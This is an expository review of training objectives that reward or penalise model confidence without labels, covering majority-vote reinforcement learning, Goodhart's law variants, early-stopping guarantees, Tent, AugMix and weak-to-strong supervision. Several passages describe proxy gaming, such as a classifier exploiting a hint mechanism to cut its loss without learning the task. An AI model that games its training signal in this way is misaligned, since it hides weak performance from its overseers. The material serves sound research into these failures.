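VC can also fall without any change in the predictions. The following example is a derivation from the formula published by Hemmati and colleagues, not one of their experiments, and it leaves out the trimming and the small constant. A binary classifier gives five inputs margins of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The ratios between neighbours are 2, 2, 1.5 and 1.5, so

VC = [(ln 2)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.5)²] / 4 ≈ 0.32

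With two classes, doubling all the logits changes a margin m to 2m/(1 + m²). The preferred class stays the same for every input.

| Logits | Margins | VC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Doubled | 0.20, 0.38, 0.69, 0.88, 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Doubled again | 0.38, 0.67, 0.93, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.11 |

VC falls by two thirds and accuracy does not change. Doubling the logits further takes VC towards zero. Training could have the same effect by enlarging the weights of the network's last layer. The labelled loss would penalise this if the model misclassified some labelled examples, because their cross-entropy grows with the logits. But if the network fits all its training labels, larger logits lower the labelled loss as well.

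The gradient of a VC penalty would pull each input's margin towards the geometric mean of its two neighbours (the square root of their product). In the example, the margin of 0.2 belongs to the second least certain prediction but receives no direct pull, because it is already the geometric mean of 0.1 and 0.4. The margin of 0.4 is pulled down towards 0.35. The pull does not depend on whether the prediction is correct.

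The published formula averages only over the central 60 per cent of the sorted margins, so roughly the lowest and highest fifths receive no direct gradient. They change only because all inputs share the same weights. The lowest fifth contains the most ambiguous predictions, where an extra training signal might have been most useful.

VC's dependence on sample size is also a problem in training, which usually computes the loss on small batches. For a smooth spread of margins, VC on a batch of 128 inputs is about 6,000 times its value on a set of 10,000. A developer who tuned the weight λ of a VC penalty at one batch size would therefore have to retune it at another. Average entropy does not have this problem, because its value on a random batch is an unbiased estimate of its value on the whole set.

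CoVo, a method from Zhang and colleagues, uses a different kind of volatility in its reward. This volatility measures how late in a chain of reasoning a language model still assigns a higher probability to some other answer than to its final one. CoVo also measures consistency, the share of reasoning steps at which the final answer is already the most likely. It represents each sampled solution as a vector whose length is its consistency and whose angle is its volatility. It averages the vectors of all solutions that end in the same answer and uses the length of the average as the reward.

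By that formula, if all the solutions in a group have the same volatility, high or low, the reward equals their average consistency. So the reward penalises differences in volatility within a group more than volatility itself. A model that always answers "0" could also have perfect consistency. Zhang and colleagues concentrate on problems where the sampled answers differ, and add a "curiosity" reward for less probable reasoning steps.

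### The marginal-entropy term

Information maximisation excludes the constant answer through its first term, the entropy of the average prediction, which is called the marginal entropy:

IM = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

The objective is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. A model that labels every image a truck with probability 1 scores zero, because both terms are zero. With ten classes, a model that gives each class a probability of 0.1 on every image also scores zero, because both terms equal ln 10. The score reaches its maximum, ln 10 (about 2.30), when every prediction is certain and the predictions are spread equally over the classes. *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (2020) uses this objective to adapt classifiers to new data and describes the desired outputs as "individually certain and globally diverse".

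The constant answer is one of many degenerate solutions. Swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" on every image leaves the score unchanged. Of the 10¹⁰⁰ ways to sort 100 images into ten classes, about 2 × 10⁹² put exactly ten images in each class, and a model that makes any of these assignments with certainty gets the maximum score. To find a good assignment, the method depends on the starting classifier and on how the network's structure limits the ways it can group images.

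Maximising the marginal entropy also implicitly assumes balanced classes. *Parametric Information Maximization for Generalized Category Discovery* (2022) explains that this entropy equals a constant minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the average prediction and the uniform distribution. Maximising it therefore pulls the predicted class proportions towards equality, whatever the real proportions are.

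Suppose that 90 per cent of the inputs belong to one class and 10 per cent to another. A model that labels all of them correctly with full certainty scores 0.33. A model that splits them evenly between the classes, also with full certainty, scores 0.69, although it must mislabel at least 40 per cent of them. Maximising the objective therefore favours the less accurate model.

Researchers have loosened the assumption of equal class proportions in several ways. *Parametric Information Maximization* estimates the weight of the marginal term instead of fixing it. *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning* (2022) criticises benchmarks that give every class the same number of test examples, and replaces the objective with a more general family that handles varying proportions better. A developer who knows the real proportions can more simply use them in place of the uniform distribution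 in the divergence. But these proportions are information about the missing labels, and they may change between deployments.

### The sharpening theorem

Language models trained on their own confidence or agreement raise the same problem in a form that allows a sharper prediction. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse majority voting. The model answers a problem N times, and training rewards every response that ends in the most common answer with 1 and every other response with 0. (The most common answer need not have more than half the votes.) Training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

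E[r] − β · KL(new model ‖ reference model)

The best solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. He and colleagues take the current model as the reference at every step. If p is the total probability of responses that end in the majority answer, solving one step completely gives

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each step multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^(1/β). Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and β = 1. If training reaches the optimum at each step, the probabilities change as follows.

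| Step | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Over three steps, the chance of a correct response rises from 40 to 93 per cent if A is correct, but falls from 35 to 4 per cent if B is correct. The rewards are the same in both cases, so the training signal contains no information about which is correct.

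The theorem states that p converges to 1 if the majority answer stays the same throughout training and every update raises its probability. In the appendix, He and colleagues replace the second assumption with a stronger one, that every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to that step's optimum. The proof needs this because a probability can rise at every step and still level off at, say, 0.5. If training reaches each step's optimum, the gap 1 − p eventually shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per step. Otherwise, it shrinks more slowly.

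In the limit, the model always gives the majority answer, but the text of its responses can still vary, because responses with that answer keep their original proportions relative to each other. If the only two solutions leading to the majority answer A had probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, they would end at 0.75 and 0.25.

The majority answer is more likely to stay the same when the model generates many responses. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 and generates only three responses, the less likely answer will be the majority 43 per cent of the time. Chance can then decide which answer training reinforces first. He et al. checked the assumptions by training separately on each of four mathematics problems, with 1,024 responses per step. The majority answer never changed on any of them, and its probability rose from between 7 and 15 per cent to over 98 per cent in 50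 steps.

The convergence also depends on moving the reference. If the penalty always compared the model with the original one, the optimum in the example would stay at 0.64. However, a fixed reference protects the model only if the penalty is strong. With β = 0.1, the same calculation gives an optimum above 0.999.

If the theorem's conditions hold for every problem in a set, the model's accuracy converges to the share of problems on which its majority answer was correct before training. This can be higher than the accuracy of single responses, but a developer could get about the same accuracy from the original model by sampling several responses and taking the majority answer. The theorem also treats each problem separately, while a real network shares its weights across problems, so training on one problem may help or harm performance on another, an effect the theorem omits.

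He et al. describe sharpening as common to all rewards of this type, but they prove it only for majority voting. For a wider group of rewards, they sketch a proof that relies on more probable responses always earning higher rewards. This can fail when a reward averages log-probabilities over a response's length. A two-token response with a probability of 0.5 per token has a total probability of 0.25 and an average log-probability of −0.69. A ten-token response with 0.8 per token has a lower total probability, 0.11, but a higher average, −0.22. The less probable response earns the higher reward, so training on this reward can favour long, predictable text over responses that the model originally gave a higher probability. He et al. also acknowledge that "self-certainty", which rewards next-token distributions far from uniform, needs a separate analysis.

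### Which forms of Goodhart's law apply

All of these failures fit Goodhart's law, but they arise in different ways and call for different precautions. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when someone selects on a noisy measure, because the checkpoint with the best score probably scored well partly by luck. Suppose that accuracy varies among checkpoints with a standard deviation of one point, and that a label-free estimate adds independent errors of the same size, both normally distributed. A checkpoint that appears two points better than average is then, on average, one point better. Selection still helps, but the gain is smaller than estimated. This effect is unavoidable with any imperfect measure, but a developer who knows the size of the errors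 can correct for it.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a measure to values where its earlier relationship to the goal no longer holds. Entropy minimisation can cause this by producing models with far lower entropy than ordinary training does. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes the extremal variant as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

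*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the frequency of very large proxy errors determines whether over-optimisation is harmful or merely useless. A correlation across ordinary models provides little evidence about how often such errors occur, because few of these models are both extremely confident and badly wrong.

Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the measure without changing the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which does not increase what the students have learned. Doubling the logits in the VC example is the same kind of intervention.

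The adversarial variant requires another agent with its own goals, such as an attacker who alters inputs to make the model confident and wrong. An ordinary training loss involves no such agent.

### A guarantee for early stopping

If optimising a proxy helps at first and does harm later, a developer could try to stop before the harm begins. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) prove in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that a stopping rule can do this if the developer knows how far apart the proxy and the true goal can be.

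The proof is geometric. It represents each policy, or rule for choosing actions, as a list of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Expected reward is the sum of each frequency times its reward, so the proxy and the true reward are directions in the space of these lists, with an angle θ between them. The space has flat walls because frequencies cannot be negative.

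Training first moves straight in the proxy's direction. If θ is below 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When training reaches a wall it has to slide along it, and the new direction may lead away from the true goal even as the proxy keeps rising. After each turn, the proxy gains less per unit of distance. The rule is to stop as soon as

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ · ‖R₁‖

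where ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, measured along the directions in which policies can differ.

A made-up example in two dimensions illustrates the rule. The possible policies form a rectangle centred on the origin, extending 2 units to the left and right and 0.8 units up and down. The proxy has length 1 and points along (0.6, 0.8). Two possible true rewards are each 74 degrees from the proxy, one to its left along (−0.6, 0.8) and one to its right along (0.94, −0.35). Training starts at the origin, moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches the upper edge at (0.6, 0.8), and then moves it right along that edge to the corner at (2, 0.8).

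| | At the wall | At the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 1.00 | 1.84 |
| True reward, if it lies to the left | 0.28 | −0.56 |
| True reward, if it lies to the right | 0.28 | 1.59 |

The proxy gains 1.0 per unit of distance before the wall and 0.6 along it. The rule's threshold is sin 74°, or 0.96, so training stops at the wall. This prevents the fall to −0.56, but it also prevents the rise to 1.59 if the true reward lies to the right. A developer who wrongly believed the angle was at most 30 degrees would use a threshold of 0.5 and continue training to the corner.

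Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 tests in small simulated environments, such as grids with rewards at some positions. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of them. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but on average it lost 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. If the assumed limit on θ is too high, the rule still prevents falls but stops earlier than necessary. If the limit is too low, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

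The guarantee doesn't carry over directly to most confidence objectives, because it assumes a fixed reward, while a model's confidence changes as the model does. Majority voting with a stable majority is an exception, since it always rewards the same answer to each problem. In that case one can derive the angle from the geometry. Suppose that each problem has K possible answers, exactly one of them correct, and that the model can adjust its answers to each problem independently. If the majority answer is correct on a share a of the problems, then

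cos θ = (a − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

With ten possible answers, the angle is 56 degrees if the majority is right on 60 per cent of problems, and 27 degrees if it is right on 90 per cent. Setting the stopping rule therefore requires a lower bound on how often the model's majority answer is right, the kind of quantity that label-free statistics are supposed to estimate. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from a more expensive source of truth, such as expert judgement. For a classifier or a language model, that means checking some of the answers.

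## Experiments that add the statistic to a classifier's training loss

Most experiments that train a classifier on a label-free statistic also keep a labelled term in the loss. This term rules out many degenerate solutions, such as classifying every image as a truck. It may not prevent them on data unlike the labelled set, because a network can classify labelled photographs correctly and still classify every unlabelled sketch as a truck.

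### Pseudo-labels and nuclear-norm maximisation

Pseudo-labelling is closely related to entropy minimisation, which pushes class boundaries into regions with little data. It treats the model's top class, called the pseudo-label, as the correct answer, so each unlabelled input adds −ln max pⱼ to the loss. Both losses reach zero when the model gives one class a probability of 1, whichever class that is.

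Pseudo-labelling and entropy minimisation treat uncertain inputs differently. With two classes and a top probability of 0.55, the slope of the loss with respect to the logit difference is 0.45 in size for pseudo-labels and 0.05 for entropy. The pseudo-label loss is steepest where the model is least certain, so many methods ignore unlabelled inputs on which the model's confidence is below a threshold.

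Neither loss rewards dispersity. If most of a batch belongs to a few common classes, the easiest way to become certain about a doubtful image is often to assign it to one of them. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Discriminability and Diversity*, address this by maximising the nuclear norm of the matrix A that holds the predictions for a batch of B unlabelled images:

L = L_labelled − (λ/B) ‖A‖∗

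Unlike low entropy, a high nuclear norm requires the predicted classes to vary as well.

The experiments tested batch nuclear-norm maximisation (BNM) with and without a distribution shift. In the tests with a shift, the network learned from labelled images in one style, such as product photographs, and unlabelled images in another, such as clip art. The accuracies below for these tests are for the unlabelled style, averaged over all pairs of styles. The CIFAR-100 test had no shift and used 5,000 labelled images.

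| Dataset | Labelled loss only | With entropy minimisation | With BNM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, no shift | 39.7% | 40.9% | 41.6% |
| Office-31, shift | 76.1% | 83.8% | 87.1% |
| Office-Home, shift | 46.1% | 64.5% | 67.9% |

Rewarding confidence helped much more under a shift than without one. The first-column results for the two Office datasets come from earlier papers, so some of the gain may reflect other differences in training. The comparison between entropy minimisation and BNM is fairer because Cui and colleagues ran both. Two pseudo-label methods that adjust for class proportions reached 85.8 and 86.8 per cent on Office-31, close to BNM.

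A harder test showed that entropy minimisation can lower accuracy on rare classes. The network had to recognise 50 kinds of animal but had labelled images of only 40. For the other ten, it started from a graph of relationships between class names. Compared with a baseline that used this graph, entropy minimisation raised accuracy on the 40 labelled classes from 77.2 to 87.5 per cent but lowered it on the other ten from 21.0 to 7.2 per cent. Overall accuracy still rose from 65.0 to 70.5 per cent, which hid the loss on those ten classes. BNM reached 88.3 per cent on the labelled classes and 39.7 per cent on the others. Its overall accuracy was fairly insensitive to its weight, λ, staying between 77.1 and 78.0 per cent for every λ from 1 to 4.

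BNM can reward too much diversity in predictions. The Office experiments used batches of 36 images, and Office-Home has 65 classes. If the classes were equally common, a random batch would contain about 28 of them, but the nuclear norm is highest when all 36 images get different classes. The network could therefore score higher by mislabelling some images than by labelling them all correctly. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that BNM may sacrifice some accuracy on common classes, and they rely on the labelled loss to limit this.

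These tests show that BNM can adapt a network to a shift when unlabelled examples of the new data are available during training, but not that it prepares a network for an unseen shift. Published results in this field may also be better than a developer without labels could achieve. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, report that most papers on domain adaptation algorithms use target labels to choose checkpoints.

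### Penalising confidence

The confidence penalty has the opposite sign. For each labelled training example, Pereyra and colleagues minimise

L = −ln p(correct class) − βH(p)

They compare it with label smoothing, which takes a small part of the target probability from the correct class and spreads it equally over all the classes, including the correct one. With ten classes and a smoothing value of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others.

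Both methods pull predictions towards the uniform distribution u, but they measure the distance in opposite directions. Up to constants, label smoothing adds KL(u‖p) to the loss and the confidence penalty adds KL(p‖u), which equals ln K − H(p). The difference matters most for extreme predictions, because label smoothing's distance keeps growing as a probability approaches zero, while the confidence penalty's levels off. For three classes with probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, the distance is 0.99 for label smoothing and 0.71 for the confidence penalty. If the probabilities become 0.9998, 0.0001 and 0.0001, label smoothing's distance rises to 5.04 and the confidence penalty's to only 1.10, close to its maximum of ln 3.

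Pereyra and colleagues compared label smoothing and the confidence penalty on six benchmarks, and the table gives results for five. The first column of results is for dropout, which switches off random units during training. They used each method in place of dropout on MNIST and combined it with dropout on the other tasks. Lower scores are better except for translation. The last column gives the weight β that worked best for the confidence penalty.

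| Task and measure | Dropout only | Label smoothing | Confidence penalty | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, error | 1.28% | 1.23% | 1.17% | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, error | 7.04% | 6.89% | 6.77% | 0.1 |
| Predicting the next word, perplexity | 78.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 | 2.0 |
| Recognising speech sounds, error | 23.2% | 21.6% | 22.0% | 1.0 |
| English–German translation, BLEU score | 23.41 | 23.52 | 23.4 | 2.5 |

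The gains are clear for word prediction and speech, but small for MNIST and almost absent for translation. The best weight varied by a factor of 25 between tasks, and finding it required labelled validation data. None of these benchmarks was designed to test a distribution shift, so the results do not show whether either method improves OOD accuracy.

The confidence penalty is hard to exploit because it is combined with a labelled loss. Giving every class the same probability would minimise the penalty but raise the cross-entropy. With two classes, the combined loss for one training example is lowest when the correct class has a probability of 0.78 if β is 1, or 0.99995 if β is 0.1. Training therefore has a finite target. A term that rewards confidence has no such balance on unlabelled inputs, because no labelled loss penalises a confident wrong answer.

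### Why both signs can help

Rewarding confidence and penalising it can both help because researchers usually apply them to different data. The penalty applies to labelled training examples, which a large network can often fit perfectly, so further confidence may only reflect memorisation. Entropy minimisation, which rewards confidence, usually applies to unlabelled examples. The network may make uncertain predictions on these because a class boundary runs through a dense group of examples, and more confidence can mean that the boundary has moved to a better place. Dhanakshirur and colleagues are an exception because they rewarded confidence on labelled solutions in their language-model experiments, but they attribute the gain to problems with several correct answers.

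*Confidence Falls Short* (2026) analyses a term equal to λ(1/K − p_m), where p_m is the top probability. In an idealised setting, a small gradient descent step on this term raises the model's certainty, and a step on its negative lowers it by the same amount. Neither effect depends on the correct label, so the term's sign carries no information about correctness. The benefit has to come from the data, the starting model or the labelled loss.

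Under a shift, rewarding confidence can raise accuracy, as in the Office experiments, but it can also make confidence misleading. *The Over-Certainty Phenomenon in Modern Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* reports that methods which reduce entropy after deployment produce poorly calibrated models. There is less evidence for penalising confidence under a shift. *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* (2023) examines training on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause errors, and finds that making the network less certain about them during training can improve its accuracy on new adversarial examples. The paper defines certainty as the variance of the logits, and the shift is a deliberate attack, so the result may not apply to shifts such as fog or a new camera.

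### Penalising inconsistency between training runs

Volatility penalties favour models whose outputs change little when something irrelevant changes, such as the random seed. Johnson and Zhang (2023), in *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training*, define two kinds of volatility for a training procedure:

- **Inconsistency (C)** is the average KL divergence between the outputs of two networks trained on the same data with different random choices.
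- **Instability (S)** is the average KL divergence between the mean outputs of networks trained on one sample of data and those of networks trained on another.

Researchers can estimate both from unlabelled data. Johnson and Zhang use them to bound the generalisation gap, which is the test loss minus the training loss. For a loss between 0 and 1, and under a mild condition on the quantities involved, the expected gap is at most

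2γ √((C + S) · I / n)

Here n is the number of training examples, γ measures how fast the loss can change with the outputs, and I measures how much information the final weights contain about the particular training set. Halving C + S lowers the bound by about 29 per cent if I stays the same. But more randomness in training tends to lower I and raise C, so reducing C may not lower the bound. I is also impractical to estimate for a large network.

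The bound limits the generalisation gap but not the test error. Across training procedures on a tenth of ImageNet, inconsistency had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the gap but −0.20 with test error. Networks trained only briefly can be consistent because they have not yet learned much. When Johnson and Zhang excluded more of the networks with a high training loss, the correlation with test error rose only to 0.13.

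They then optimised consistency directly. They trained two networks at once with different random choices, and each network minimised

L = L_labelled + β · KL(other network's output ‖ own output)

with β = 1. The labelled term rules out a pair of networks that agree because they have learned nothing. On Food-101, a set of food photographs in 101 classes, consistency training lowered the test error of a strong network from 6.00 to 5.77 per cent. This roughly doubles the computation, but giving the ordinary method twice as many updates did not help, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. Ensembles improved too. A single smaller network had an error of 17.1 per cent, an average of two ordinary networks 15.0 per cent, and an average of two trained for consistency 14.1 per cent.

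For unlabelled data, Johnson and Zhang had to change the loss. They compared each network with one whose weights were a running average of the other's, and ignored inputs on which this averaged network's confidence was below a threshold. Without these changes, the networks could get stuck in a high-entropy state where they agreed because both were uncertain. With 4,000 labelled and 41,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, the revised penalty lowered the error of an existing method from 4.33 to 3.95 per cent. Part of this gain may come from rewarding confidence, because the averaged network usually has lower entropy than the one learning from it.

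All of these tests used images from the same datasets as the training images. Johnson and Zhang did not test consistency training on out-of-distribution data, and their bound assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution.

### Consistency under image changes

A different volatility penalty compares a network's predictions for several versions of the same image. This stability is related to confidence. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves that if altering an image flips the predicted class, the gap between the original image's two highest logits was at most √2 times the length of the vector of logit changes. For example, an alteration that lowers the top logit by 1 and raises the second by 1 can flip the prediction only if the original gap was at most 2.

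But training for stability differs from training for confidence. Doubling all the logits raises confidence, but it also doubles the logit changes caused by altering the image, so exactly the same predictions flip. A network therefore cannot reduce its flips by scaling up its last layer, though it can by ignoring the image.

The best-tested loss of this type is part of AugMix. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, make two altered versions of each labelled image. They apply random sequences of operations such as rotation, mix the resulting images and blend the mixture with the original. The loss is

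L = L_labelled(original) + λ · JS(p_original, p_altered1, p_altered2)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence from each of the three predictions to their mean. Suppose the probability of "cat" is 0.9 for the original and one altered version, and 0.6 for the other. With two classes, the mean is 0.8 and the divergence is 0.059. The divergence would be zero whether all three probabilities were 0.9 or all three were 0.6, so the term rewards agreement between the versions rather than high confidence.

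Hendrycks and colleagues tested AugMix on images with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and weather. To keep the test fair, they removed from training the operations that overlapped with these corruptions. The table gives average error rates for four network designs. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, was the best or nearly the best of the earlier methods on each dataset.

| Corrupted dataset | Standard training | Mixup | AugMix |
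|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 29.0% | 23.5% | 12.5% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 55.6% | 52.6% | 38.3% |

AugMix maintained accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and improved calibration on both clean and corrupted ones. It also made predictions flip less often between neighbouring frames in slowly changing sequences of ImageNet images. The flip rate, measured relative to that of AlexNet, an older network, fell from 57.2 to 37.4 per cent.

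This is stronger OOD evidence than the results for BNM or consistency between training runs, because the networks never saw the test corruptions. But the figures combine the effects of the altered images and the consistency loss, so they do not show how much the loss contributes. The method also needs information that the network's outputs do not contain, because someone has to decide which alterations preserve the label. Assuming that a slight rotation does so is usually safe for animals, but the same assumption would be wrong where orientation determines the label, as when a half-turn makes a 6 look like a 9.

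### A network that asked for free hints

The labelled term protects training only if the network cannot avoid it. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, built a classifier that could partly do so. Besides its class probabilities p, the network produced a separate confidence score c between 0 and 1. During training, a low score bought a hint, which blended the correct answer y into the prediction:

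p′ = c·p + (1 − c)·y

The loss was then

L = −ln p′(correct class) − λ ln c

The second term penalises the network for using hints. This was meant to limit hints to examples the network was likely to get wrong, so that c would become a useful measure of confidence.

The network sometimes relied on hints instead of learning difficult class boundaries. For example, suppose it gives the correct class a probability of 0.2 and λ is 0.1. Without a hint, the loss is 1.61. The total loss is lowest at a score of c = 0.11, which raises the blended probability to 0.91 and cuts the loss to 0.31. The hint also reduces the slope of the loss with respect to the network's own probability for the correct class from 5 to 0.125, so training pushes that probability up less strongly. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned the task.

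DeVries and Taylor fixed this by giving hints on only half of the examples. On the other half, the network trained on the ordinary labelled loss. They also had to prevent the opposite failure, in which c drifted to 1 for every input and stopped carrying information. They set a budget for the confidence term and adjusted λ after every update, raising it when the term exceeded the budget and lowering it when the term fell below. Once a network fitted all its training examples, it had no mistakes left to learn from and began to assign low confidence to easy images, so DeVries and Taylor altered the training images heavily to keep some of them difficult.

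With these changes, the score detected unfamiliar images well. In one test, a network trained on CIFAR-10 had to reject images from other datasets while accepting 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images. It accepted 41.6 per cent of the unfamiliar images when it used the top class probability, and 19.2 per cent when it used c. Classification error on CIFAR-10 rose slightly, from 5.28 to 5.44 per cent. The test measured OOD detection rather than OOD accuracy, because the unfamiliar images belonged to none of the network's classes.

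### Labels from a weaker model

The labelled term also gives less protection when the labels are unreliable. OpenAI studied this case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), as a model for the future problem of humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers trained a small language model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

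PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent and the ceiling is 90 per cent, a student that scores 75 per cent has recovered half the gap.

A student trained only to imitate its supervisor may learn its mistakes. The researchers therefore added an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) gives the formula as

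L = (1 − γ) · CE(student, weak label) + γ · CE(student, student's own predicted class)

CE is the cross-entropy, and γ rises linearly from zero to a chosen maximum during training. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the student's predicted class for a yes-or-no question is "yes" if the probability of "yes" exceeds a threshold t. The second term is a pseudo-label loss, but here it competes with a label that may be wrong.

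The weight γ determines whether a disagreement between the student and the supervisor can persist. Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, the supervisor's label is a firm "no", and the threshold t is 0.5. The two loss terms together act like a single label that gives "yes" a probability of γ. If γ is 0.75, training pulls the student towards 0.75, and it continues to disagree. If γ is 0.25, training pulls the student below the threshold, its predicted class changes to "no", and both terms then push it towards the supervisor's answer. This calculation treats each example separately, whereas a real network shares its weights across examples. The same calculation applies when the student is wrong and the supervisor is right, so the method can help only if the student is right in enough of the disagreements it keeps.

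The results fit this account. Across 22 language tasks, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent when the smallest supervisor taught the largest student. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than simple imitation. On some tasks it had little effect or lowered accuracy, such as those where larger models did worse even with correct labels. Where the loss helped, the student copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. In a few cases the student matched the correct answers more often than the weak labels it had learned from.

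The researchers checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, which could have made the results look better than they would be in practice. To limit this, they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks. They also point out that today's models were trained on a great deal of human-level text, so good answers may be easier to draw out of them than out of a system more capable than any human. The study varied label quality but not the input distribution, so it provides no direct evidence on out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

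Later work found a smaller benefit. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) applied the confidence loss to GPT-2 models judging whether responses were harmless, and found only a slight improvement. It gave the confidence term a weight of 0.2 because the term was unstable on small batches, whereas *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) used 0.5 for medium-sized models and 0.75 for large ones. With a weight of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5, the student can keep disagreeing with the supervisor only when the supervisor is close to undecided, which may partly explain the small gain. The 2025 experiments obtained a more consistent improvement by swapping the roles of the student's prediction and the weak label in the labelled cross-entropy loss.

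### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search removes the labels altogether. It trains a small classifier, called a probe, on a language model's internal activations for pairs of opposite statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". If the probe gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, the loss is

L = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to sum to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second rewards confidence, because a probe that always answered 0.5 would otherwise achieve the lowest possible loss.

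The main objection is that truth is only one of many features with these properties. A probe that marks every true statement as false also has a loss of zero. So does one that detects whether a character in the text would agree with each statement, provided the character would agree with exactly one of every pair. A few labelled pairs would reveal a reversed probe, but they would reveal the character probe only if they included statements the character is wrong about.

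### Volatility in certainty as a regulariser

No published work appears to have tested VC as a regulariser since Hemmati and colleagues proposed it. The success of other volatility penalties only weakly supports the idea. AugMix compares predictions for versions of one image, which should be the same, and Johnson and Zhang compare two networks' predictions for the same input. VC compares the margins of different images, and a good classifier need not be equally confident on a clear photograph and an ambiguous one.

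A useful experiment would train networks with and without the VC term, choose the term's weight without using labels from the shifted data, and measure accuracy on unseen shifts. Since all three of Hemmati and colleagues' networks already used label smoothing, the experiment would also need to separate VC's effect from that of smoothing, and compare VC with a simple term that either rewards or penalises entropy.

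## Experiments that minimise entropy on shifted test data

Test-time adaptation updates a trained classifier without a labelled loss. The classifier receives unlabelled images from a new distribution and is updated on each batch it classifies. Experiments with entropy as the only loss give the most direct evidence of how optimising confidence affects an image classifier on OOD data.

### How Tent works

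Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced the method that most later work builds on. It changes only the network's normalisation layers, which rescale each channel (a feature that the network computes across the image):

x′ = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training. Tent throws away the training values of μ and σ, then repeats four steps for each batch of test images:

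1. Compute μ and σ from the batch.
2. Classify the images.
3. Average the entropy of the predictions and take one gradient step on γ and β to reduce it.
4. Keep the new γ and β for the next batch.

The network classifies each batch before updating on it, so each batch benefits only from updates made on earlier batches. γ and β make up less than 1 per cent of the network's parameters, and the rest stay fixed. When Wang and colleagues updated all the parameters, the network never did better than it had without adaptation.

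Step 1 does not optimise anything, so its effect has to be separated from that of the entropy step. The table gives error rates on the most severe corruptions of two datasets. For these tests, Wang and colleagues adapted the network to the whole test set before measuring its error.

| Test images | No adaptation | New μ and σ only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% |

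Most of the improvement came from recomputing μ and σ. The entropy step reduced the error by a further 3.0 and 5.3 points. On ImageNet-C, with the online protocol above, it cut the error from 49.9 to 44.0 per cent, a record low in 2020.

Tent also failed on some datasets. It raised the error of a network trained on handwritten digits from 71.3 to 79.8 per cent when adapting it to photographs of house numbers. It gave no improvement on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, whose images are newly collected photographs rather than artificially corrupted ones. Across the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-100-C, entropy and labelled loss both fell in most cases. But the rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.22, so the size of the drop in entropy was a poor guide to how much the model had improved.

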